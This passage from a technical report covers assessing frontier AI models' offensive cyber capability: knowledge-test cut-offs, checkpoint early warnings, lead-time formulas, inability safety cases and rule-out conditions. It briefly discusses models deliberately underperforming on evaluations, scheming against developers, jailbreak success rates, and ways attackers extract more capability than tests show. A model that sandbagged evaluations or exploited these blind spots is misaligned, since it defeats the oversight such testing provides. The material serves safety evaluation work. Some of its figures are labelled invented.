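If an audit finds a dangerous model below the cut-off, the assessor should first find out why it scored low. If the cause was refusals or a broken prompt, the assessor should fix the screen and rescore any other models the problem may have affected. If the model answered properly but did badly, the assessor has to lower the cut-off below its score and give a hands-on test to every previously excluded model that scores above the new cut-off. This is possible only if the assessor has kept the old scores, along with the version of the questions and the settings used.

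Three other changes should lead to a review even when the audits are clean:

- **Better elicitation.** New agent software or a larger token budget changes which models count as dangerous. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, so the assessor should rerun some of the old validation models at the new budget before moving the cut-off.
- **A new capability threshold.** If a developer rewrites its definition of High, the old list of dangerous models may no longer be right.
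- **More dangerous models in the group.** With the error rates in the example, the break-even point falls from 64*A* at 10 per cent dangerous to 29*A* at 20 per cent and 17*A* at 30 per cent, although neither the questions nor the cut-off has changed.

Lowering the cut-off puts more models above it, so *f* approaches 1 and the saving, (1 − *f*)*A* − *K*, eventually falls to zero. This happens quickly with a saturated question set, because dangerous and harmless models get similar scores. The assessor should then replace the questions with harder ones, or drop the screen and start with automated hands-on tasks.

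A screen can also stop being useful for one part of the testing while remaining useful for another. Given the figures above, it is already hard to justify as a way to save Cybench fees. It makes more sense as one of several factors in choosing which models get two weeks of specialists' time, and the assessor can reset the cut-off for that choice whenever the team's capacity changes.

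## Using test scores as early warnings during training

Besides applying a cut-off to existing models, developers can run tests that need few resources on a model while it is still training, and use the scores to decide when to start building safeguards. The scores must rise before the dangerous ability appears, do so reliably for every kind of model the developer trains, and leave enough time to build the safeguards. They don't have to show that the model is dangerous.

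How long a developer has to prepare safeguards depends on when the risk begins. According to the Frontier Model Forum, attackers with few resources usually become a serious concern only once a model is widely available, so a developer can deal with that risk close to release. But a model that takes unexpected actions on its own could do damage inside the company, and a well-equipped attacker might steal the weights during training. Safeguards against these risks have to be ready as soon as the capable checkpoint exists.

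### Tests on checkpoints

Before training starts, the assessor picks indicators that the new model is unlikely to saturate and collects earlier models' scores at comparable stages. The stage matters because a half-trained model may not yet follow instructions, and the forum notes that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. An early checkpoint could look reassuringly weak next to last year's finished model, however capable it later becomes.

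The assessor then tests each checkpoint and compares the result with the trend. If the indicator is the length of task a model can complete, and that length has been growing exponentially, the comparison is:

```
expected length = h · 2^(t/D)
departure, in doublings = log₂(observed length ÷ expected length)

h = task length on the trend line at some earlier date
t = months since that date
D = doubling time in months
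```

Suppose the trend predicts 60 minutes and a checkpoint reaches three hours. That is 1.6 doublings above the trend, which puts the model about seven months ahead if the doubling time is 4.7 months. Earlier models will have scattered around the trend line too, so the assessor should investigate departures larger than the usual scatter.

If the indicators jump sharply in a risky area, the forum recommends investigating immediately and testing more thoroughly. Developers who confirm the jump may tighten security for the rest of training, change who has access, and add guardrails before their own staff use the model. Some have begun to build dashboards that show the indicators in real time. The forum admits that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability, and that it is hard to extrapolate from early checkpoints to the finished model. A jump is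 therefore a poor basis for forecasting the model's final abilities.

A reassuring result on one checkpoint doesn't cover later ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint had finished it in three of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a gap that large would appear nearly one time in five even if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

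After each post-training run, Google DeepMind checks various checkpoints for a material change in ability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It may also use lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests, and it may apply the same check to models behind the frontier.

### Perplexity in a single field

Perplexity gives a reading earlier in training than most benchmarks. To calculate it, the assessor takes a text the model hasn't seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

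```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

N  = number of tokens in the text
pᵢ = probability the model gave to the i-th token
```

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity on them is 4. For cyber, an assessor can divide a model's perplexity on security writing by its perplexity on general text and track the ratio. The figures below are invented.

| Checkpoint | General text | Security text | Ratio |
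|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.25 |
| A quarter of the way | 7.9 | 8.7 | 1.10 |
| Halfway | 7.8 | 7.4 | 0.95 |

If a model's predictions of security text get much better while its predictions of general text barely improve, that points to specialised training, intended or not. The security text should be newer than the model's training data, because a model also predicts text well if it has memorised it.

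A falling ratio shows that the model is learning the field, but nobody has published how far the ratio must fall before the model gains hands-on ability. Perplexity is most useful in pre-training because it misses much of what post-training adds.

Perplexity on security text can also help explain an unexpectedly low test score, which the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to investigate just as they would a jump. The cause may be a broken test or deliberate underperformance. A more ordinary cause is post-training, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can lower its score on security questions from one checkpoint to the next without removing the knowledge. If perplexity is still falling while the question score drops, the assessor should suspect refusals or a faulty prompt and rerun the questions on a low-refusal version of the model. The forum wrote in 2025 that deliberate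 underperformance by a model acting on its own did not yet appear to be a significant risk, though some developers had started cross-checking answers for it.

### Knowledge scores as an alarm

Knowledge scores rise before models succeed at hands-on tasks. GPT-4o answered almost 88 per cent of the CTFKnow questions in 2024. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026. An alarm set at 85 per cent on CTFKnow would have gone off roughly two years before any model could complete that attack.

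But the test-score alarm would probably have stayed on ever since for nearly every large model, including many that could not get far into a simulated network. An alarm that goes off for every model doesn't change the probability that any particular one is dangerous. A developer can't spend two years preparing emergency safeguards on that basis.

Raising the alarm level doesn't solve the problem. An alarm set at 90 per cent on WMDP-Cyber would have gone off for Grok 4.20 but not for the newer Grok 4.5, and then gone off again for Grok 4.6.

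Test scores are more useful as warnings for small models and specialised training runs, because those scores start lower and have more room to rise. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model that gets 60 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, and a later checkpoint gets 66. Both versions answered the same 2,000 questions, so the assessor can count the answers that changed. If 300 went from wrong to right and 180 from right to wrong, the net gain is 120 questions, with a standard error of about √(300 + 180), or 22. That gain is more than five standard errors, which is too large to be luck. If the model's chemistry score hardly moved over the same period, the training is adding security knowledge in particular.

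The lead time is short, because a fine-tuning run may last only days. But a short run is easy to pause, and the developer can test the checkpoint on Cybench before continuing. A knowledge test is therefore a reasonable early warning, provided that someone runs it during training and compares the score with the parent model's.

Knowledge test scores give a much weaker early warning when the training consists of practice at hacking tasks, which may add few new facts. But the developer knows what is in the training material, which is an earlier warning than any score, and it can schedule hands-on tests of the checkpoints before the run begins.

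### Measuring partial progress

Hands-on tests can also give early warning if they record how far a model gets. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers experimenting with partial credit and tasks of increasing difficulty, which may show progress on a hard task before any model completes it.

The Last Ones suits this approach because its 32 steps can be counted. A simple model shows why the number of completed steps changes first. In the model, an agent has the same chance of getting through each step and stops at its first failure.

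| Chance of getting through each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

The average number of steps more than doubles between the first two rows, but the chance of finishing stays so low that ten attempts at the 90 per cent level would most likely produce no success. An assessor who recorded only completed attacks would see no progress until the model was close to succeeding regularly. Real agents retry failed steps, and some steps are much harder than others, so the true curve is less smooth.

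AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes on The Last Ones, a cyber range, against the number of tokens used, with a band from the worst run to the best. For a warning, the best run at the largest token budget matters more than the average, since an attacker can try many times. Once models finish the range, the number of steps completed is no longer useful as a warning. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had also finished it, in three of ten attempts.

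AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is harder to score because it has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps to count. Pass-or-fail scoring showed no success for GPT-5.6 Sol and full success for Astra. Help Net Security reports that the network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research, so testers could instead measure progress by counting how many of them a model controls.

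Breaking an attack into very small pieces brings back the saturation problem. Irregular found only modest differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its single-skill challenges, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, already passed 94 per cent of the network-attack exercises and 85 per cent of the vulnerability exercises. Astra could gain at most 6 and 15 points. With scores that high, the exercises also could not warn of a leap like the one AISI saw. A partial score is useful only if it includes some tasks that the current best model fails.

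### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Under its rules, Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. For cyber risk, the evaluations test how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, which the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes as the focus of its risk modelling. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's test suite, makes clear that the tests it presents are set below the level of difficulty that would justify drastic action.

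Google DeepMind designs the threshold in its current framework to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually involving safeguards. If the company decides that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may raise the threshold instead. Google DeepMind's earlier *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* was firmer. If a model reached the evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests.

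Some models have already triggered Google DeepMind's cyber alert. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from an organisation that grades AI companies on safety, lists a model that crossed the alert threshold for Google DeepMind's "Cyber Uplift Level 1" without reaching the level itself. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party copy of Google's document, reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the threshold but remained below the critical level, though the newer model was more capable.

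This is how an early warning should work at first, with the alert triggered while the danger is still some way off. But a yes-or-no alert can't show how much of the buffer Gemini 3.1 Pro used up. After the first alert, Google DeepMind has to track the remaining distance by other means, and outsiders can't do so unless it publishes the scores. If it raises the threshold so that a new alert can trigger, that alert will come with less notice.

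### Lead-time arithmetic

If ability grows exponentially, the lead time depends on the doubling time and on how far below the dangerous level the alarm sits:

```
lead time = D · log₂(1/a)

D = doubling time in months
a = alarm level as a fraction of the dangerous level
```

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, and requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. At that doubling rate, an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level would give 9.4 months of warning, the time needed for two doublings.

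| Doubling time | Alarm at a half | Alarm at a quarter | Alarm at an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 5.0 months (highest when one model is left out) | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 14.1 months |
| 4.1 months (lowest when one model is left out) | 4.1 months | 8.2 months | 12.3 months |
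| 2.5 months (invented) | 2.5 months | 5 months | 7.5 months |

The developer doesn't get all of the 9.4 months, because a model might cross the alarm level the day after a test and nobody would know until the next one. With six months between tests, the interval Microsoft allows, and two weeks for hands-on confirmation, the developer could have as little as 2.9 months left. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase roughly meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. With three months between tests and the same two weeks for confirmation, the developer would have at least 5.9 months.

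The formula can also be used to set the alarm level from the warning time needed. If safeguards take three months to prepare, tests are three months apart and confirmation takes two weeks, the developer needs 6.5 months of warning. The alarm then has to go off at or below 38 per cent of the dangerous level if the doubling time is 4.7 months, or 16 per cent if it is 2.5 months.

These calculations assume that the dangerous level is defined as a task length, but no capability threshold is defined that way. AISI warns that its trend can't show when models will reach any particular threshold. The measurements are also less reliable for long tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. If the dangerous level were a 40-hour task, an alarm set at a quarter of that length would go off at ten hours, near the limit of what the suite can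 measure.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. If the true task length is twice the measured one, the warning comes one doubling, or 4.7 months, late.

### When models outrun the trend

A developer using AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time would have expected 16 months of notice from an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level. By February, a new estimate had cut that to 9.4 months, although the tests had not changed.

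Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both estimates, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It also could not say precisely how far ahead they were, because the suite had too few tasks that were hard enough for them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

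A jump to twice the expected task length removes one doubling, or 4.7 months, of lead time, and a jump to four times the expected length removes all 9.4 months. If one model is just below the quarter-level alarm and the next has four times its task length, the new model will trigger the alarm and reach the danger level at about the same time. Only tests on the new model's checkpoints could have given any notice.

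Later forecasts did no better. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The configuration mistake that gave the models a head start may explain part of that error. But cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress had outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. In December, The Jakarta Post quoted AISI as having "no evidence" that the acceleration would slow.

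Developers should therefore plan with a shorter doubling time than the latest estimate, and set the alarm low enough that one unusually large jump in scores between models can't pass both levels. This will cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response is a few days of hands-on testing.

### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how short the notice can be. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this conclusion on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

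On 1 September OpenAI said it believed the model was at Critical. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. The first release came 27 days after the first public statement. On AISI's February trend, an alarm that went off at about 88 per cent of the dangerous level would give the same 27 days' notice.

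OpenAI did use the four weeks to guard against outside misuse. It reports that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts on Astra still succeeded. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more for accounts it considers risky and tested it against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. These measures built on safeguards for earlier models, so four weeks isn't a good guide for a developer starting from nothing.

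The tests may have given no lead time for risks inside the company. OpenAI's framework calls for Critical safeguards during development, but staff were already working with the model by the time the tests raised the possibility that it needed them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High, could have served as an earlier warning. In June 2025, OpenAI had announced extra safeguards for biology while its models were still approaching the High level in that field. A developer could do the same one level up and start building the controls for Critical as soon as any of its models reaches High. It might build them months before they are needed, but the most expensive part, securing the systems it uses to train and test models, would protect the High model in the meantime.

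## When a low score can rule a model out

A knowledge test measures what a model can recall, while a capability threshold describes what an attacker could do with the model. To conclude from a low score that a model is below the threshold, an assessor has to connect the two. The argument has four premises:

1. An attack at the level of the threshold requires certain knowledge.
2. The questions test for that knowledge.
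3. The model scored low because it lacks the knowledge, and the testers made a full effort to get its best performance.
4. Neither the model nor the person using it can make up for the missing knowledge in another way.

If all four are true, the model is below the threshold. If any is false, the argument fails, although the model may still be harmless.

### What an attack requires

Cyberattackers need to know a lot, but they can often learn it during the attack. Targets reveal version numbers, error messages and sometimes source code, and many systems come with their manuals installed. An agent usually loses a few seconds on a wrong command, so trial and error can replace some knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum gives laboratory skill as an example of a bottleneck for biological weapons, and a failed attempt in the laboratory can waste weeks of work. The forum also warns that experts can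 pick the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model that fails the test may still help an attacker in ways nobody evaluated.

A model that advises a beginner through a chat window has to know things the beginner doesn't, so a low score is good evidence that it would be a poor adviser. A low score is weaker evidence about a model running as an agent, which can read the target's files. OpenAI's definition of High includes automating whole operations, so ruling out High requires evidence about the model as an agent as well as an adviser.

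A low total score can also hide strong knowledge of one kind of attack. Suppose 200 of 2,000 questions concern web applications, and a model gets 95 per cent of those right and 45 per cent of the rest. Its total is 50 per cent, but it may know enough to break into a website, and an attacker needs only one way in. The assessor should therefore check the score for each kind of attack, provided the test has enough questions on each.

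### Getting the model's best score

Assessors have the most control over the premise about effort, and they can borrow standards for it from hands-on testing. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers give their testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and elicit its capabilities as well as the relevant attackers could. They also provide enough engineering time to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

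*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says testers should keep improving the prompts, agent software and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Less effort may be enough if the attackers are unskilled. Testers can't fully match a government with a private collection of vulnerabilities to train on, so the paper recommends setting the threshold conservatively.

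These checks are fairly easy to run on a knowledge test. The assessor can test a low-refusal version of the model with several prompts and long reasoning, then fine-tune a copy on half the questions and test it on the other half. If the score barely changes, the model probably doesn't know the answers. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a model to underperform deliberately, but can't rule that out.

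### Making up for missing knowledge

The weakest premise is that nothing can replace the missing knowledge. An attacker has at least four ways around it.

An agent with internet access can look up a flaw it was not trained on. In the CTFusion study, web search nearly doubled an agent's score, though some of that gain came from finding published solutions. An assessor can measure the effect of lookup by repeating the questions while giving the model a fixed offline library of manuals and vulnerability reports. Open web search is less suitable because the answers to public question sets may be online.

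**Using existing tools.** Exploitation kits such as Metasploit contain working attacks on known flaws, and an agent can run these attacks and read their output without knowing how the flaws work. But the model adds danger only if it does something an attacker couldn't do with the kit alone, such as working through hundreds of networks at once.

Fine-tuning on CTF-Dojo's few hundred training records raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 points. Attackers can fine-tune a model if they have its weights or if the developer lets customers do so.

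**Getting help from a stronger model.** The forum points out that a model with good ideas but poor execution could work with one that has the opposite strengths to get past a bottleneck that stops each of them alone. It gives no measurements of such pairs. In the MOTP run described earlier, GPT-4o captured the flag when guided by a list of smaller questions. A stronger model could supply similar guidance, though its safeguards might block the requests.

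*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolding, the software around an agent, to get more cyber ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also warn about models combined with small specialised tools, and recommend evaluating how models interact.

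A model that scored low on the questions but well on hands-on tasks would be the most direct evidence against the premise. xAI's cards give both scores for five models, and none is a clear case. But five models from one developer are too few to show that such models are rare, and CTF-Dojo suggests how somebody could produce one.

Safety arguments usually treat each claim as true, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that giving each one a probability would be more accurate. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of three claims: the attack requires the knowledge, the questions cover it, and the testers got the model's best score. The assessor is only 60 per cent sure of a fourth, that nothing can replace the knowledge. If these doubts are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.95³ × 0.6, or 51 per cent. Even if they aren't, the probability can't exceed 60 per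 cent. Being certain that the questions cover the knowledge would raise the 51 per cent only to 54.

Evidence that the model is bad at using substitutes for knowledge would help rule it out. Looking up a flaw takes some skill, because the model has to notice what it doesn't know, find the right document and apply it to the target machine. A model that also does badly on reasoning, coding and tool use will probably do this badly too. Low general scores therefore support a rule-out in a way that a low security score alone can't, and an assessor should be suspicious of a low security score alongside high general ones.

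### Comparison with a model already tested

An assessor can avoid some of these questions by comparing the new model with a reference model that has already gone through hands-on tests. If the reference model was below the threshold and the new model is no better at any relevant skill, the new model should be below the threshold too. The forum's relative capability assessments work this way. To keep the comparison fair, developers use the same prompting techniques on both models, check that neither was trained on the test questions, find out whether low scores come from refusals, and compare the models at the same stage of development.

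The comparison still depends on the knowledge tests ranking the two models correctly. With Grok 4 Fast as the reference, Grok 4's WMDP-Cyber score would have made it look no more capable, although it did better on Cybench, perhaps by chance. Grok 4 also scored higher on the chemistry questions, so including them would have prevented this mistake. This is a reason to require that the new model score no higher on any relevant test, including general ones.

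The EU code has a similar rule. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model's scores on suitable light benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
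- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that it has risen.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. It can then skip independent external evaluation for that risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a full text of the same chapter, also exempts a developer from updating its model report every six months if the model is similarly safe for every risk it has identified.

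The reference model must also have either completed the code's full assessment with an acceptable result or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the model well, which it can assume for its own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

A reference model with an acceptable result can still be highly capable, because the assessment takes safeguards into account. A developer could compare a new model with a highly capable one that has the same strong safeguards. In that case, "similarly safe" is not evidence that the new model is below a capability threshold, so readers who see the phrase need to know which kind of reference the developer used.

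The exemption for older models is reasonable for cyber, since OpenAI didn't consider even its best models dangerous in April 2025. But the older models' hands-on tests used older agent software. A model from early 2025 may do considerably better with today's tools and token budgets, so the assessor should rerun the tests before relying on the old results.

Small allowances can also add up. If each new model may score two points above the last and then becomes the next reference, the limit rises ten points in five generations without a hands-on test. The code seems to prevent this, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment based on a comparison can't become a reference. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for developers well behind the leaders, avoids the problem by comparing models with a fixed date. Its conditions include that a model's general ability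 is behind the early-2024 frontier, and that it scores substantially below early-2024 models and human experts on easy-to-run tests of dangerous abilities.

Scores alone can't make two models comparable if people will use them under different conditions.

| What to hold equal | A difference that misleads | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and agent software | The reference had only a command line; the new model will have web search | Rerun the reference with the new tools |
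| Elicitation | Testers spent two weeks on the reference and an afternoon on the new model | Give both the same effort, with refusals off, and use each model's best score |
| Access to fine-tuning | Customers can fine-tune the new model but not the reference | Fine-tune both on security material before comparing them |
| Release of weights | The developer can withdraw the reference but not the new model | Judge the new model by what attackers could make of it over several years |

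Equal token budgets may not be enough, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made better use of extra tokens. If the new model is from a later generation, the assessor should raise the budget for both models until the scores level off. Microsoft treats opening a model to fine-tuning as a material change that calls for another deep assessment, even if the model itself has not changed.

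The benchmarks are another weak point. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes safety benchmarks for risks such as cyber offence as still in development, and proposes using them together with measures of general capability. For now, a comparison based on one security question set is weaker evidence than the code's wording might suggest.

Some developers compare their models with freely available ones instead. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the developer drops certain protections for model weights if an open-weight model is already more capable. This can be a sensible way to spend a security budget, but the comparison shows only that theft of the weights would add little danger. If the open-weight model is above the threshold, the new one may be above it too.

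### Safety cases built on inability

Other industries call a written argument of this kind a safety case. It is structured, backed by evidence, and argues that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers keep them up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. For AI, the simplest version is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which a developer claims that a model can't cause serious harm even if it tries, but offers the sketch as an illustration rather than a sufficient case.

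Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for cyber that a developer would have to fill in for a real model. It begins with the easiest dangerous scenario, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with it is unlikely to help with harder ones. In their example, a person with some technical background but little security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.

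To show this, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The tasks are adequate only if failing them implies that the scenario is no cause for concern. The template then requires several kinds of evidence:

- outside checks on the choice of scenarios and tasks
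- experiments with people at different skill levels, or expert estimates, to show what each score means
- the test results, with an independent review
- a record of the elicitation, including transcripts and fine-tuning
- plans to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the case and take the model offline in an emergency

A knowledge test could contribute to such a case but would be a poor substitute for the tasks. The developer would have to show that people who score low on the questions can't carry out the attack, but a person with a search engine can look up many of the answers. The template also calls for testing the model as an agent, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than the attacker would in a conversation with the model.

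The case should support a claim specific enough to test. In METR's example framework, a model reaches the cyber risk tier if it can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers can check this directly with hands-on tasks, but no percentage on a question set corresponds to eight hours of expert work. Similarly, Microsoft suggests that its documentation could list tasks that are essential to a high or critical rating and that the model reliably fails.

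Goemans and colleagues also list ways a case can go wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. One is that developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that their model does badly on. This is especially easy with question sets, since a developer can run five in a day and report only the lowest score. A developer can avoid this by naming the set before running it.

Safety cases also go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a Google DeepMind argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The reviewers note that the company is trying to build many of the abilities that would undermine its case. They want each case to justify how long it is valid and describe the behaviour that would end that period. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that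 developers discover new abilities only through testing that resembles real use, so the evidence has to be recent and reproducible.

For a model that doesn't change, the main threat is better elicitation, which gives a rough way to set the expiry date:

```
months of validity = (W − R − E) / g

W = hands-on score that counts as a warning, in per cent
R = reference model's hands-on score
E = allowance for measurement error, in points
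g = points per month that similar models gain from better tools and prompting
```

Suppose the warning level is 60 per cent, the reference scored 25, and the assessor allows 10 points for error. If similar models gain 15 points in six months, *g* is 2.5 and the rule-out lasts ten months at most. It's safer to rely on it for only six months, the interval Microsoft uses for its screen. The EU code sets no fixed time limit on its exemption, although developers must update their reports when something materially undermines them. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Six months is a long time to leave a model in use if the reference lost its status because someone found it to be dangerous.

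An expiry date is much less useful for open weights, because the developer can't take them back when the date passes. In the example, attackers with better software could reach the warning level after about a year. Developers should therefore publish weights on the basis of a rule-out only if the margin covers the years when people will be using them.

### Four invented models

All the figures in this section are invented. Each model scored below a cut-off of 75 per cent on the security questions with refusals turned off. The capability threshold is OpenAI's High level.

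| Model | Security questions (%) | Chemistry questions (%) | Coding benchmark (%) | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | 41 | 44 | 6 | Open weights |
| Code model fine-tuned on security tasks | 66 | 47 | 38 | Through the developer's servers |
| Large model trained without security text | 49 | 88 | 71 | Open weights |
| Distilled copy of a frontier model | 72 | 74 | 55 | Through the developer's servers |

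**The small general model.** An older model from the same developer, twice the size, scored 52, 55 and 11 on the same three tests. Even after testers gave it search and fine-tuned it on security write-ups, it solved only one of Cybench's 40 tasks. The new model scores lower on all three tests, and the 11-point gap on 2,000 security questions is about seven standard errors. With the older model's 2.5 per cent on Cybench as the reference score and a gain of half a point a month, which is plausible for a model too weak to use better tools well, the formula gives almost eight years. The assessor can rule the model out and skip the specialists' tests, even though the weights will be public. A developer with working agent software should still run Cybench, since it costs little.

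**The code model fine-tuned on security tasks.** Fine-tuning raised this model's score on the security questions from 60 to 66 and left its chemistry score at 47, so the training taught it something specific to security. The questions can't show how much it learned about carrying out attacks. It scored 10 per cent on Cybench before fine-tuning. A gain of the size CTF-Dojo produced would more than double that, while the score on the questions might hardly change. The parent model isn't a valid reference because the fine-tuning is what differs between them. The assessor can't rule this model out and should run hands-on tests immediately. If the Cybench score is still about 10 per cent after proper elicitation, that result can support a rule-out. If it has reached 25 or 30, specialists should take over.

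The large model trained without security text has a genuinely low security score, because the developer removed the relevant material before training. But the model is strong at everything else, and its chemistry score of 88 is 39 points higher than its security score. On the five Grok models, the two scores were always within ten points of each other, and the chemistry scores followed Cybench results at least as closely as the security scores did. The chemistry score is therefore the better guide to what this model could do once it had the missing facts. It can read code, and an attacker could give it manuals or fine-tune the published weights on the text that the developer left out.

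The low score can't rule the model out. The assessor should run hands-on tests on the model as it is, then with an offline security library, and then after fine-tuning on security text. If the model's weights are open, the assessor should go by the highest of the three results. Filtering may still reduce the danger, but the assessor should use the tests to check whether it does. METR's example framework includes filtering training data to reduce chemical and biological risks, but not cyber risks. One likely reason is that much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge.

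**The distilled copy of a frontier model.** The parent model is at High, and the developer trained the smaller copy on the parent's answers and on records of its work as an agent. A small model can store fewer facts, so it could score lower on the questions while still working in some of the same ways as the parent. Comparing Grok 4 Fast with Grok 4 suggests the opposite, but xAI's figures are too noisy to settle the question, and Grok 4 Fast may not be a distilled model.

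The assessor can't rule out the distilled copy either, and OpenAI's lighter treatment of models distilled from a parent below High wouldn't apply. But the developer may not need to run the expensive hands-on tests. The copy scores below its parent on every test, so the developer can assume that it is at High and give it the parent's safeguards, which is the forum's other form of comparison. The developer would need the hands-on tests only if it wanted weaker safeguards for the copy or decided to publish its weights, since safeguards on the developer's servers wouldn't apply to downloaded weights.

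### Conditions for a defensible rule-out

A low score on a knowledge test can support a rule-out without new hands-on tests if all of these conditions hold:

1. **A specific claim.** The record names the capability threshold, the kinds of attacker and the form of release that the rule-out covers.
2. **Refusals switched off.** Testers used the version with the fewest safeguards, counted any remaining refusals as missing answers, and tried several prompts and long reasoning.
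3. **No hidden speciality.** The model also scores low on each kind of attack for which the set has enough questions.
4. **General weakness.** Scores on reasoning, coding and tool use are low too. A security score far below the general scores calls for hands-on tests.
5. **A known training history.** The developer hasn't fine-tuned the model on security tasks, removed security knowledge from it, or distilled it from a model at the threshold. An assessor who can't find out should assume the worst.
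6. **A tested reference.** A model with recent hands-on results was clearly below the threshold, and the new model scores no higher on any relevant test.
7. **Equal conditions.** The reference had the same tools, elicitation and access to fine-tuning as the new model will have, and the same form of release.
8. **An independent check.** Somebody outside the development team has reviewed the argument, and the model can still come up in the random audits of low scorers.
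9. **An expiry date.** The rule-out lapses after six months, or sooner if the margin is small. It lapses at once if the developer fine-tunes the model, adds tools, raises its reasoning budget or opens it to customers' fine-tuning, or if new results put the reference in doubt. For open weights, the margin has to last as long as people are likely to use the model.

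## Judging knowledge scores in model documentation

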